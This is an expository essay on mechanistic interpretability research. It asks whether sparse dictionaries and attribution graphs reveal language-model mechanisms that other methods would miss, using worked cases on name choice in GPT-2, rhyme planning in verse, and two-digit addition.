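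Newer models are stronger than Opus 4.1, so these results are best read as a lower limit on what agents can do. But all six tasks had published answers, and the agent was told which components to study. An agent that makes experiments easier to run may also make attribution graphs easier to read, which would lower $r$ along with $t$. The reply is plausible, but to support it an agent would have to find, without a dictionary, a mechanism that was not yet in the literature.

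### A worked case: how GPT-2 chooses between two names

For one mechanism, we know what targeted methods found before anyone applied a dictionary. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small, an open model that OpenAI released in 2019, continues with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how it does this in *Interpretability in the Wild*. Each attention layer has 12 heads, which move information between tokens independently of each other, and the researchers identified 26 heads that are mainly responsible for the behavior. Some heads detect at the second "John" that the name has appeared before. Others pass this information to the end of the sentence, where a last group copies a name other than the repeated one.

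The last group of heads uses two signals to determine which name to avoid. The token signal carries the repeated name itself, and the position signal carries information about where that name first appeared. To separate them, Wang and colleagues patched in the outputs of the heads that send these signals, taken from sentences where one signal was altered. They measured the gap between the model's scores for the two names, which is normally about 3.55 in favour of the correct one. The position signal clearly mattered more. The gap fell to 2.45 when the names were randomised and the position signal was intact, but to −0.99 when the position signal was reversed and the name was intact, which means the model scored "John" above the correct name.

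It remained unclear what the position signal consisted of. Patching from sentences with longer openings left the gap almost unchanged (3.57 compared with 3.56), so the signal was not the name's absolute position in the text. Wang and colleagues expected it to be mostly the distance between the two mentions of the repeated name, but they had no complete answer and called this one of the most interesting questions for further work. Variengien, answering a reader's question online, also described the signal as a relative pointer but said the evidence for this was quite small.

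The result is consistent with the distance hypothesis, but the test could not rule out an explanation based on the word "and". The longer openings changed neither the distance between the two mentions nor the "and", which joins the two names in all 15 sentence templates.

In *Tiny Mech Interp Projects*, Nanda considered another possibility, that the model records something like "this is the second name in the sentence", and wrote that he would not easily have thought of this without the earlier study. He and a colleague, Wes Gurnee, spent an afternoon on the general idea. They ran GPT-2 small on strings of seven random words of varying length and trained a probe to tell from the activations which word in the sequence a token belonged to. The probe did clearly better than chance, especially for the early words. However, Nanda had not fully separated a word's place in the sequence from its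 absolute position, did not show that the model used the information, and found nothing that pointed to "and".

In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues trained SAEs on the outputs of GPT-2's attention layers. They rewrote the output of layer 5 as a sum of latents plus an error term, then deleted the latents one at a time. Deleting any of three latents noticeably narrowed the gap between the model's scores for the two names. These latents were active on texts with repeated words that had appeared earlier just before or just after "and". They therefore hypothesized that the position signal records which side of "and" the repeated name was on. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) used the same circuit to score SAEs against dictionaries built from attributes chosen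 in advance.

Two tests without SAEs checked whether the model records which side of "and" the repeated name is on, by patching the outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the name's second mention. In the first test, the new sentences had different names and extra text at the start and between the two mentions, but the repeated name stayed on the same side of "and". This preserved 93% of the gap, on a scale where deleting the outputs counts as zero. In the second test, the only change was from "and" to "alongside", and only 43% of the gap remained. That swap should have made little difference if the model were recording "second name in the sentence". Some of the 43% may come from the token signal, since the names stayed the same.

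Researchers already knew a position signal existed, so the finding is new only in its details. It is a fairly strong example of this kind of finding because the earlier team had published a different expectation.

Another method could certainly have found it in principle. The confirming tests used only patching. A program could have replaced each word of a template in turn and patched in the results. The templates have fewer than 20 words, so it would have reached "and" quickly. This is close to the kind of detail that Lindsey and colleagues concede brute force could find.

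It is less clear whether anyone would have done so in practice. The question was public for about a year and a half, and the two attempts described here did not find the answer. The 2022 study even contained a clue. It had found that two of the heads behind the position signal attend to the token right after the repeated name's first mention, which is "and" in one of the two name orders. But the attempts were small, just part of an appendix and an afternoon's work, so while they show that the answer was easy to miss, they are weak evidence of what a determined search would have found.

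The dictionary team also had a good deal of help. They knew from the 2022 study which layers and which token to examine, and Nanda, who had proposed the rival guess, was a coauthor. A fair attempt to re-derive the finding with rival methods would start from the same information. The dictionary contributed the last step, a short list of candidates that included "and".

Kissane and colleagues credit Ge and colleagues with also finding latents related to "and" in this task, again using SAEs. They also thank Keith Wynroe for independently making related observations, but don't say how he made them. If he did so without a dictionary, that would be the best available evidence that one was not needed.

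The agent that Haklay and colleagues built also studied this circuit. Its task was to describe what each head does, and it wrote new prompts to test whether its descriptions applied more generally. The paper highlights four of these prompts, which use different verbs and different people, or in one case a company and its client, but all four still have "and" between the two parties.

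## Checking that a surprising finding is true of the model

A fault in a dictionary can look like a surprising finding about the model. If a latent reflects a quirk of the dictionary's training, nobody will have predicted it, and no probe, prompt or data search is likely to find it. Some published findings have needed correction. Researchers revised their interpretation of the circle in which language models arrange the days of the week, and some apparent differences between two versions of a model came from the dictionary used to compare them.

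Surprising findings also start with less evidence behind them. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of true findings and 20% of false ones pass a certain test. A finding that researchers already thought 60% likely rises to 87% when it passes. One that they thought 10% likely rises only to 33%, and it has to pass three such tests to reach 91%. That calculation assumes the tests go wrong independently of each other, so the checks should differ in kind:

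1. Fix the labels and groups of latents, write down the predicted effect, and then change those latents in the original model. The finding fails if the output stays the same or changes in some other way.
2. Change randomly chosen latents by the same amount. If they have about the same effect, the first result shows only that a large enough push disturbs the model.
3. Train a second dictionary from another random start and repeat the analysis. A different explanation of the same behaviour is a bad sign.
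4. Train a dictionary on a copy of the network with random weights. If an equally convincing latent appears there, it does not reflect anything the model learned.
5. Try texts that contain the surface cue without the concept, and texts that contain the concept without the cue. The label is wrong if the latent follows the cue.

### The right output by another route

The first check has to use the original model because a transcoder can reproduce a layer's output in a way that the layer does not. Two sorting algorithms can likewise return the same list after different steps. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives a small example. The model computes the absolute value of each number in its input, using two units per number:

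$$|x_i| = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

A transcoder trained on random inputs learned almost exactly these units. Olah then made one particular input, $\mathbf{p} = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$, 5% of the training data. The transcoder now learned an extra latent that responds to $\mathbf{p}$ and outputs $\mathbf{p}$, with constants $\lambda$ and $b$:

$$\mathbf{p}\cdot\text{ReLU}(\lambda\,\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{x} - b)$$

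The ordinary latents for the first three numbers shifted so that they no longer fired on $\mathbf{p}$. The sparsity penalty is lower for one active latent than for three, so training favours memorising a common input. The model itself does not treat $\mathbf{p}$ specially, so a researcher who looked only at the transcoder would wrongly report that the model had memorised it.

Changing the second input would expose the mistake. In the model, the first output depends only on the first input. The memorising latent responds to the sum of the first three inputs, so in the transcoder a change to the second input also affects the first output. When Olah penalised differences between how the model's and the transcoder's outputs respond to small input changes, the memorising latent disappeared, though some of the other latents remained slightly inaccurate. Olah describes the work as very preliminary.

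Cross-layer transcoders, the kind used for the published attribution graphs, add another risk. Their sparsity penalty depends on the combined length of everything a latent writes to later layers. A latent that writes equally to four layers incurs at most twice the penalty of one that writes to a single layer, because the combined length grows with the square root of the number of layers. An early latent can therefore write the end result of a longer computation directly with little added penalty. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows, in a small logical network whose workings are known, that the transcoder can replace a computation of several steps with a sum of one-step routes.

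Ameisen and colleagues found a possible case of skipped steps in a language model. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer showed Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforcing each other from layer to layer, but the cross-layer transcoder did not. If the error is usually to skip steps, then an intermediate step in a graph is more credible than a direct route, and in the Dallas example the path through Texas is more credible than the path that skips it.

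A sparse dictionary can reproduce a model's output with low error and still represent the model's components inaccurately. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a test model whose true components are known. Transcoders reproduced its output with an error of about 1%, but the output vectors they learned had an average cosine similarity of only 0.709 with the true ones (identical directions score 1 and unrelated ones about 0). SAEs did worse, at 0.465. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) separately measures how well a transcoder reproduces each MLP's output and how well the whole model predicts text when transcoders replace its MLPs. Transcoders fell between two versions of a rival method based on the model's own neurons on the first measure, but were substantially further from the original model than any neuron-based version on the second.

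### Interventions that could have failed

Ameisen and colleagues test an attribution graph by choosing a range of layers, calculating once what the MLPs there would output if certain latents were stronger or weaker, and holding the outputs at those values. Later layers then respond freely, except that attention patterns stay as they were. Holding the outputs fixed avoids counting a latent's effect twice when it writes to several layers, but it also makes direct effects match the graph almost by construction.

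Suppose a graph shows that latent A excites latent B, B excites C, and C makes the word X more likely. With attention fixed, the link from A to B is just a multiplication by known weights, so the real test is whether suppressing A also affects C and X.

| Result | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Suppressing A lowers B | Very little, because the procedure nearly guarantees it |
| Suppressing A lowers C, in a layer after the range | The model passes the effect on as the graph predicts |
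| Suppressing A makes X less likely | A matters to the answer, if random latents do not do the same |
| Replacing A with an alternative produces the answer that fits the alternative | The strongest evidence, because few other explanations predict that particular answer |

The swap of Texas for California in the Dallas example belongs in the last row.

Ameisen and colleagues also measured agreement over 20 prompts. The influence of one latent on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of deleting the first latent in the original model. Some of that agreement must come from direct links that were almost certain to pass this test. They then disturbed the original model and the patched replacement in the same way and compared the resulting changes. One layer later, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further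 layers. The graphs are therefore least reliable for long chains of steps, which are often the most interesting part of a finding.

The experimenters also have some freedom in these tests. They typically try several layers and keep the one with the largest effect. They often set latents to negative multiples of their original values, because setting them to zero changes too little. In one case the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Suppressing the latent for "say a word with A in second place" had a minor effect at a strength of −1 and a clear one at −5. Ameisen and colleagues think such strengths are needed because an intervention captures only part of a mechanism. They may be right, but stronger interventions are also more likely to disrupt the model for unrelated reasons.

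To control for this, researchers can repeat the test with random latents that are active on the prompt. They need to match the number of latents and the size of the change, and search the same layers and strengths. If none of 99 random sets moves the output towards the predicted answer as far as the chosen latents do, an effect that large would arise by chance at most about once in 100 tries. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders in a Structured Continuous Model* proposes controls of this kind, using random single latents to test one latent and random pairs to test interactions. It applies them to a small network that forecasts the volatility of a stock-market fund, where the correct concepts are known.

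### Which latents come back

An SAE starts training from random numbers, and a different start can lead to a different dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs of about 33,000 latents on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model, using the same text in the same order. They paired the latents to be as similar as possible, and counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner. Only 42% of latents were shared, and only 30% for SAEs of about 131,000 latents on the larger Llama 3 8B. Across nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of latents appeared in just one.

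A latent with a good label did not always recur in the other dictionary. One latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1 in an automatic test. The latent paired with it in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10. SAEs with a sparsity penalty shared more latents than SAEs that keep the $k$ largest values, and larger dictionaries shared fewer than smaller ones.

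A latent that fails to recur may still reflect something real, since each dictionary has room for only some of what the model represents. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* by comparing 96 SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a latent had a close match in about 75% of the other dictionaries. Most latents recurred in nearly all of them, while a smaller group almost never did. These figures are not directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's, because the model, dictionary size and matching rule all differ.

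The unstable latents fired less often and mostly responded to fragments of words, punctuation and similar details. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them as stable ones, to make up for their lower activity, but this still did much less damage to reconstruction and next-word prediction. The unstable latents of different dictionaries lay in much the same region of the activation space, though, so the dictionaries seem to have divided that region differently.

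To check a claimed mechanism, it is better to ask whether a second dictionary leads to the same explanation than whether it contains the same latent, because a group of latents may recur even when its individual members do not. The two dictionaries could still share an error, since they minimise the same loss. For example, a transcoder that memorised Olah's repeated input would probably memorise it again if trained from a different random initialisation.

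### Latents in a network that has learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of them. In one version, they replaced each weight matrix with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. In another, they kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent input tokens) and randomised most of the other weights. In a third, they used the models as they were before training. As a control, they used the trained model but gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared, which removed any consistent link between tokens and activations.

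A language model labeled 100 latents sampled from each SAE and tested the labels. For the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models.

Random networks may produce such latents because text already has a sparse structure. If an input is a combination $\mathbf{D}\mathbf{z}$ of a few active properties $\mathbf{z}$, multiplying it by random weights $\mathbf{W}$ gives $(\mathbf{W}\mathbf{D})\mathbf{z}$. This changes the directions but not which properties are active, so an SAE can still find them. Heap and colleagues treat this as one possible explanation and leave open whether random networks also make their inputs sparser.

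The study undermines high label scores as evidence that a model has learned something. As Heap and colleagues say, it does not show that the latents of trained models are meaningless. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while those in random networks responded to only one or a few. The study casts little doubt on intervention results, because a random network has no competent behaviour for a latent to explain. Comparison with a random network matters more for a latent that represents a single word than for a mechanism whose parts, when altered, change the model's answers as predicted.

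*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* compared trained SAEs with partly random dictionaries, in which either the directions or the activation patterns were random. The partly random dictionaries scored 0.87 against 0.90 for trained SAEs on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on detecting known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing the model's behaviour. On artificial data with known features, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of those features while explaining about 71% of the variance. The editing result is the most worrying for claims about mechanisms, because it suggests that a successful intervention may be weak evidence that the dictionary found the right parts.

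### "Reasoning" latents that respond to words

To find latents that represent reasoning, several research groups have compared latent activity on worked solutions with activity on ordinary text. Worked solutions also contain more words such as "wait" and "let", so this comparison cannot separate latents that represent reasoning from latents that respond to its usual vocabulary. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested the 100 latents that best separated the two kinds of text in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset.

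Ma and colleagues inserted a few of the words or phrases most associated with each latent into ordinary text. The latent's activity rose measurably in 45% to 90% of cases, depending on the combination. That range includes small effects, and it is higher because they classified each latent by its strongest result across several ways of inserting words. In the 14 combinations reported in most detail, 23% to 66% of latents showed a large effect.

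For each latent that passed, a language model generated a hypothesis about what it detected, then wrote possible counterexamples to the "reasoning" label. These were texts without reasoning that might activate the latent, and reworded versions of the reasoning passages that activated it most. A text without reasoning counted as a false alarm only if it activated the latent at more than half its highest activation on the original passages, and a reworded passage counted as a miss only if activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. None of the 248 latents tested this way qualified as a genuine reasoning latent. Many activated on openings such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

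Ma and colleagues give a reason to expect this. Suppose an activation contains a fixed cue plus a varied component of strength $b$ spread over $m$ directions. Under a sparsity penalty $\lambda$, the average share of the varied component's squared size that survives is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{m}}{2b}$$

With $\lambda/b = 0.4$, at most 5.4% survives if the component is spread over 100 directions, and at most 0.3% if over 225. The cue is much easier to keep because it lies in one direction. This simplified model covers how an SAE encodes an activation but not how it learns its dictionary.

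Despite these results, the models may still have internal representations of reasoning. Reasoning could be spread over many latents, or a latent could combine a cue with some part of it, and Ma and colleagues allow for both. Their test texts were also only 64 tokens long, which makes it hard to detect a latent that responds to a long argument. But the results show why a successful intervention is not enough to establish that a latent's label is right. Strengthening a latent for "wait" may make a model write "wait" more often and produce longer answers, even if the latent represents only the word.

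## Planning ahead in rhyming verse

The way Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming verse is a good first case for the three questions. Lindsey and colleagues said which mechanism they had expected, and in at least six later papers, researchers looked in other models for the mechanism Lindsey and colleagues reported.

The researchers gave the model the heading "A rhyming couplet:" and the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it,". Choosing the most likely token at each step, the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have improvised, starting the line without a settled ending and then picking a last word that fit the rhyme and the sense. Or it could have planned, settling on a likely ending first and then writing a line that led up to it. The researchers expected improvisation, with latents for the rhyme and latents for the meaning jointly promoting "rabbit" at the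 end of the line.

### The graph and the interventions

The attribution graph, traced back from the word "rabbit", instead led to the line break between the two lines, which the model reads as a token. The main path has three steps:

1. Latents active on "it", the last word of the first line, activate latents for rhymes with "eet", "it" or "et".
2. The rhyme latents activate latents for possible endings, including "rabbit" and "habit". These are active on the line break, before the model has written any of the second line.
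3. The latents for possible endings activate others, just before the end of the second line, that make the model output "rabbit".

The carrot alone might have activated a latent for rabbits, but carrots have nothing to do with "habit", whose latent is also active on the line break. The rhyme must therefore be responsible for at least part of the activity there.

A second graph, for the word "like" in the middle of the line, showed the same "rabbit" latents promoting latents for comparisons, which are active before phrases such as "like a". So the ending seems to influence the words that lead up to it. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" latents, the model rewrote the line as "His hunger was a powerful habit", without the comparison.

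The researchers suppressed the latents for "rabbit" and "habit" and strengthened a latent for "green" taken from another poem. To find out where this intervention mattered, they applied it to one token at a time. The last word changed only when they intervened at the line break. The "green" latent responds to the word in all sorts of text, including misspellings, so it represents the word and is not specific to planning.

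These tests used one couplet, so the researchers also injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light," it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green" in one run and "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit" in another. Neither line rhymes with "light", but both lead naturally to the injected word.

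The researchers found latents for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. They suggest that the transcoder may lack latents for some planned words, or that the model may not always plan.

### What earlier work had suggested

Anthropic wrote in its summary for general readers that "our guess was that Claude was writing word-by-word without much forethought". This matches the technical paper, but both accounts appeared after the result. The literature better shows what other researchers could have expected by March 2025.

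There was already much evidence that networks represent things they have yet to produce. In 2023 Pal and colleagues decoded tokens beyond the next one from a language model's activations, and found that changing those activations could alter later output predictably. In June 2024 Jenner and colleagues reported that a chess-playing network represents good future moves and uses them to choose its current one. Others had studied how networks learn to plan in Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes. Lindsey and colleagues also cite a study that predicted the topics of coming paragraphs from activations at the line breaks before them. In February 2025, a month before the poetry result, Dong and colleagues published probes that predict features of a model's response from its activations on the prompt.

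Most of this work on language models showed that information about later text was present, which is weaker than showing that the model plans. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, whose output a probe could predict many tokens ahead even if the model did no planning. The paper uses the word "planning" only for models that meet two conditions. An internal representation must cause the model to produce a particular later word or concept (forward planning), and it must also cause the model to write a context that suits that word or concept (backward planning).

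Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?*, had drawn a similar distinction. A model might compute something now specifically because it will help with a later token, which they call pre-caching. Or the information it needs for the next token might also be useful later, which they call breadcrumbs. Their experiments with models the size of GPT-2 pointed mostly to breadcrumbs, though pre-caching became more important in larger models. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) also supports the breadcrumbs explanation. In Gemma 2, the features that contributed most to predicting tokens further ahead tended to be those useful for the next token.

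In early 2025, an informed researcher had reason both to think that a large model might plan and to doubt it. The general finding that language models represent some of their future output confirms an earlier idea. But nobody seems to have proposed, even in outline, that a model writing verse chooses a rhyme word before starting a line and then writes towards it, and the researchers themselves had guessed the opposite. The finding can seem more obvious in hindsight than it was, because many people who write verse start from the rhyme.

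The more specific claims are new in their details. The model's use of the line break is the least impressive, because a program could have found it by testing each token in turn, and earlier work had already found information about upcoming text at line breaks. It would have been harder to guess that "rabbit" and "habit" would both be active, or that "rabbit" would push the model toward writing a comparison.

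### Finding rhyme plans without a dictionary

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, used a much cheaper method on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They collected first lines that ended in each of ten rhymes, and averaged the model's activations at one token for each rhyme. To push a line that ends in "wing" towards rhymes with "light", they added this vector to the activation:

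$$\mathbf{s} = 1.5\,(\bar{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{-ight}} - \bar{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{-ing}})$$

The researchers added the vector at a single token and let the model write the second line. After "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Gemma 2 9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With the vector added, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The researchers used 85 lines per rhyme, but a few examples were enough for the most capable models.

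Adding the vector at the last word of the first line worked in every model. Adding it at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, obtained a similar result with probes and activation patching. They trained probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the rhyme word a model would later use. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models, probes at the line break did clearly better than probes at the first word of the second line. But on ordinary text, a probe predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than a guess based on word frequency.

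To see whether the models used this information, Ma and Rui replaced the activations at one token with those from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma 3 27B, replacing them at the line break in all layers changed the second line to the new rhyme in 67% of samples. In the other 13 models, the figure was between 0% and 7%. Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B had strong probe results at the line break, but their rhymes changed in only 1% and 2% of samples.

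This is an example of a probe finding information that a model barely uses. In most of these models, the rhyme depends on the last word of the first line, and later tokens attend to it. In Gemma 3 27B, this role moves to the line break at around layer 30. Ma and Rui traced most of the transfer to five attention heads. Patching all five together recovered a 57% shift, compared with at most 63% from replacing the whole activation in one layer. They used only five pairs of poems, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

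| Study | Models | Changes at the end of the first line | Changes at the line break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | "Green" and "rabbit" latents had no effect in the one couplet tested this way | The injected word ended the line in 70% of cases |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 open models | Redirected the rhyme in all of them | Pronounced effect in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B only |
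| Ma and Rui | 14 open models | Redirected 75–85% of lines in the largest model of each family | 67% in Gemma 3 27B, 0–7% in the others |

The two open-model studies have two large models in common, and they agree that Gemma 3 27B uses the line break and Qwen3 32B does not. Size alone can't explain which models use it, because Llama 3.1 70B is much larger than Gemma 2 9B, yet only the smaller model shows the effect.

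These methods are better at finding a planned rhyme than a planned word. Maar and colleagues tried to make models end a line with "light" instead of "night", or the reverse. The probability of the intended word changed by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. The open models may mostly plan a sound and choose the word later, or averaged differences may be too crude to isolate a word. Either way, the result is weaker than the one with "rabbit" and "green" in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

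### Do open models write towards the rhyme?

Researchers disagree more about backward planning. To test for it, Maar and colleagues gave each model second lines it had written, without the first line or the last word, and asked it to supply the missing word. The models chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the rest of the line must have contained clues to the rhyme. Lines that the researchers had steered towards a new rhyme contained about equally strong clues to that rhyme.

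Hanna and Ameisen found little backward planning in couplets by five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They used transcoders and attribution graphs, so their study tests whether the finding generalises, but not whether it holds up without a dictionary. The graphs showed little sign of a plan when the larger models began the second line. Near the end of that line, latents for "almost at the end of a line of poetry" made the model retrieve the rhyme from the first line. This is close to the improvisation that Lindsey and colleagues had originally expected from Claude.

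When Hanna and Ameisen weakened the latents for the original rhyme and strengthened those for another, the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. The wording the models produced under this steering didn't seem to help them reach the new rhyme, since they were just as likely to reach it from their original wording with the steering still on.

The tests differ enough that both results could be right. Maar and colleagues hid the first line, so a weak hint in the wording could affect the answer. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and continued pushing the model towards the new rhyme, which could have masked a weak hint. The Qwen3 models may adjust a few words to suit a rhyme without choosing the last word in advance.

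Planning over shorter distances is easier to find. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model must choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen found latents for the coming noun, and strengthening them helped models choose "an" where they had wrongly chosen "a". The smallest models always chose "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right. Maar and colleagues found that steering towards a different answer changed the article in all 23 of their models. These results meet both conditions for planning, but the models are planning only one word ahead.

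### A replication that had to be narrowed

In April 2026, Jacopin claimed in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* to have replicated the poetry finding in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Six methods that did not use a dictionary, including probes, averaged differences and patching, failed to redirect rhymes in Gemma 2 2B, but changing transcoder latents worked. That looked like good evidence that a dictionary was necessary.

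However, it worked at the last token of the prompt, directly before the rhyme word, and not at the line break. Jacopin corrected the paper in July and limited the claim about dictionaries to the six methods tested. A follow-up, *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026), explains why the position matters. The search had selected latents that directly promote particular output words. Strengthening such a latent just before the model chooses a word can make the model output that word, whether or not it had planned anything. Random latents also had their greatest effect at that position, though the effect was far smaller.

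Jacopin then ended the prompts at a line break, so that the models had to write the whole last line. In Gemma 2 2B, strengthening a latent for "around" made that word the first in 703 of 720 lines but did not change the rhyme. A typical line, "Around the beach he soon found out", kept the poem's original rhyme. Patching the entire activation at the line break, with no transcoder, produced the other rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without patching. The experiment could have detected a shift of about 1.4%.

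Jacopin treats this result as a limit on where the mechanism occurs rather than a refutation, because the models had at most 2.6 billion parameters. The result also removes the best argument that only a dictionary could have found rhyme planning, because the dictionary did not find planning at the line break in these models either.

### Was a dictionary needed?

The open-model studies show that patching or averaged differences can reveal a rhyme plan at the line break in at least some models. Both methods existed well before March 2025, so a researcher who already wanted to know whether a model plans its rhymes could have tried them on every layer and every token near the end of the first line. Even the test in which Maar and colleagues hid the first line, which needed only the model's outputs, could have suggested that the model writes a line to fit its ending.

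But the researchers in all of these studies knew of the original result. They cite it, and several tested at the line break because of it. Ameisen worked on both the original study and the one with Hanna. The researchers who used simpler tools knew what to look for, so they showed only that those tools could have found the rhyme plan in principle.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) come closer to showing that another exploratory method could have suggested the idea. They trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. Like a sparse dictionary, this method needs no list of concepts. When they applied it to Claude Opus 4.6 at the line break in the carrot couplet, the descriptions mentioned a rabbit.

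The researchers then changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese" in the description, turned it back into an activation, and steered the model with the difference. One line it produced was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". This worked only about half the time, and some of the other lines were odd. The researchers also knew which prompt and token to examine, and five of them, including Lindsey, had worked on the original study. Still, a reader who didn't know about the earlier result might well have noticed the rabbit in the description.

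### How far the evidence supports the claim

The strongest evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans ahead is that injecting a particular word produced a line that ended in it. A large random disturbance might spoil a rhyme, but it is unlikely to make a poem about moonlight end in "green". The result also looks different from the effect Jacopin found in small models, where the injected word came straight after the line break. In Claude, it came at the end of the line, after words that suited it. The effect of the "rabbit" latents on "like" is further evidence of backward planning.

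The claim that planning occurs only at the line break is weaker. It rests on one poem, and the latents tested represented whole words, so the test would probably have missed information about the rhyme's sound stored on the line's last word, "it". In Gemma 2 9B, the attention heads that carry the rhyme forward read from both the last word and the line break. In Gemma 3 27B, Maar and colleagues blocked attention to one of these tokens at a time, and the model still planned well. Claude could also have a second route through the last word.

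Jacopin also points out that the published account omits steering strengths and baseline probabilities. This makes the position test hard to repeat exactly, and nobody outside Anthropic can run it on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The missing baselines matter less for the 70% result, because few of those poems would have ended in "rabbit" or "green" by chance.

The finding should count as new for rhyming verse, at least in outline. The evidence for it is strong in the poems where the researchers found planned words, but it does not show that Claude plans every rhyme, let alone that language models in general do. The dictionary led the researchers to a mechanism they had not expected. Simpler tools have since found a related mechanism in at least two open models, so the argument for using the dictionary is that it suggested what to look for. Nobody has yet tested whether another method would have revealed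 the mechanism to researchers who did not already know to look for it.

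## How a model adds two numbers

By March 2025 several research groups had published accounts of how language models add, so addition is a good test of what a dictionary contributes to a question others have already studied. Ameisen and colleagues traced the prompt "calc: 36+59=", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "95". The attribution graph supported neither of the two methods that Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) mentions as possibilities. One is memorising the answers to huge numbers of sums, and the other is the school method of adding the last digits, carrying the one and then adding the tens.

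### The graph for 36+59

To find out what each latent does, the researchers ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and recorded the latent's activation at the equals sign. They plotted the results on a square, with one number on each axis. A latent that responds to only one of the numbers makes stripes parallel to an axis. All pairs with the same total lie on one diagonal, so a latent for "the sum is near 92" makes a diagonal band. A latent that depends on the last digits of both numbers makes a grid of dots spaced ten apart. These plots describe a latent completely for two-digit addition, so labelling it takes much less guesswork than usual.

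In simplified form, the graph has two paths from the numbers to the answer:

1. **Size:** latents for "add something near 57" feed a latent for "something near 36 plus something near 60", which feeds one for "the sum is near 92".
2. **Last digit:** latents for numbers that end in 6 and in 9 feed a latent for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9", which feeds one for "the sum ends in 5".

The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, and the next nearest is 85. The model therefore doesn't need to carry anything, as long as its estimate of the size is less than 5 out. (The full graph also has a path of intermediate precision.)

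Ameisen and colleagues compare the latents in the middle of each path to entries in a lookup table, and they give a mathematical reason why something of the kind has to exist. A latent adds up its inputs and activates if the total is high enough. If $u(a)$ and $v(b)$ are the contributions of the two numbers and $c$ is a constant, the total is $h(a,b) = u(a) + v(b) + c$. It follows that

$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = h(1,3) + h(2,4)$$

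A latent for "the sum is 5" would have to activate on both pairs on the left. It would then also activate on at least one of the pairs on the right, although they add up to 4 and 6. No latent can compute the sum of two separate numbers in one step, so there must be another latent in between.

The same argument holds for a model's own neurons if each one applies a single threshold to a single weighted sum. But the neurons in Llama 3, a family of open models from Meta, multiply two weighted sums, so the constraint does not apply to them. A transcoder trained on a model like that might need a lookup step that the model does not use.

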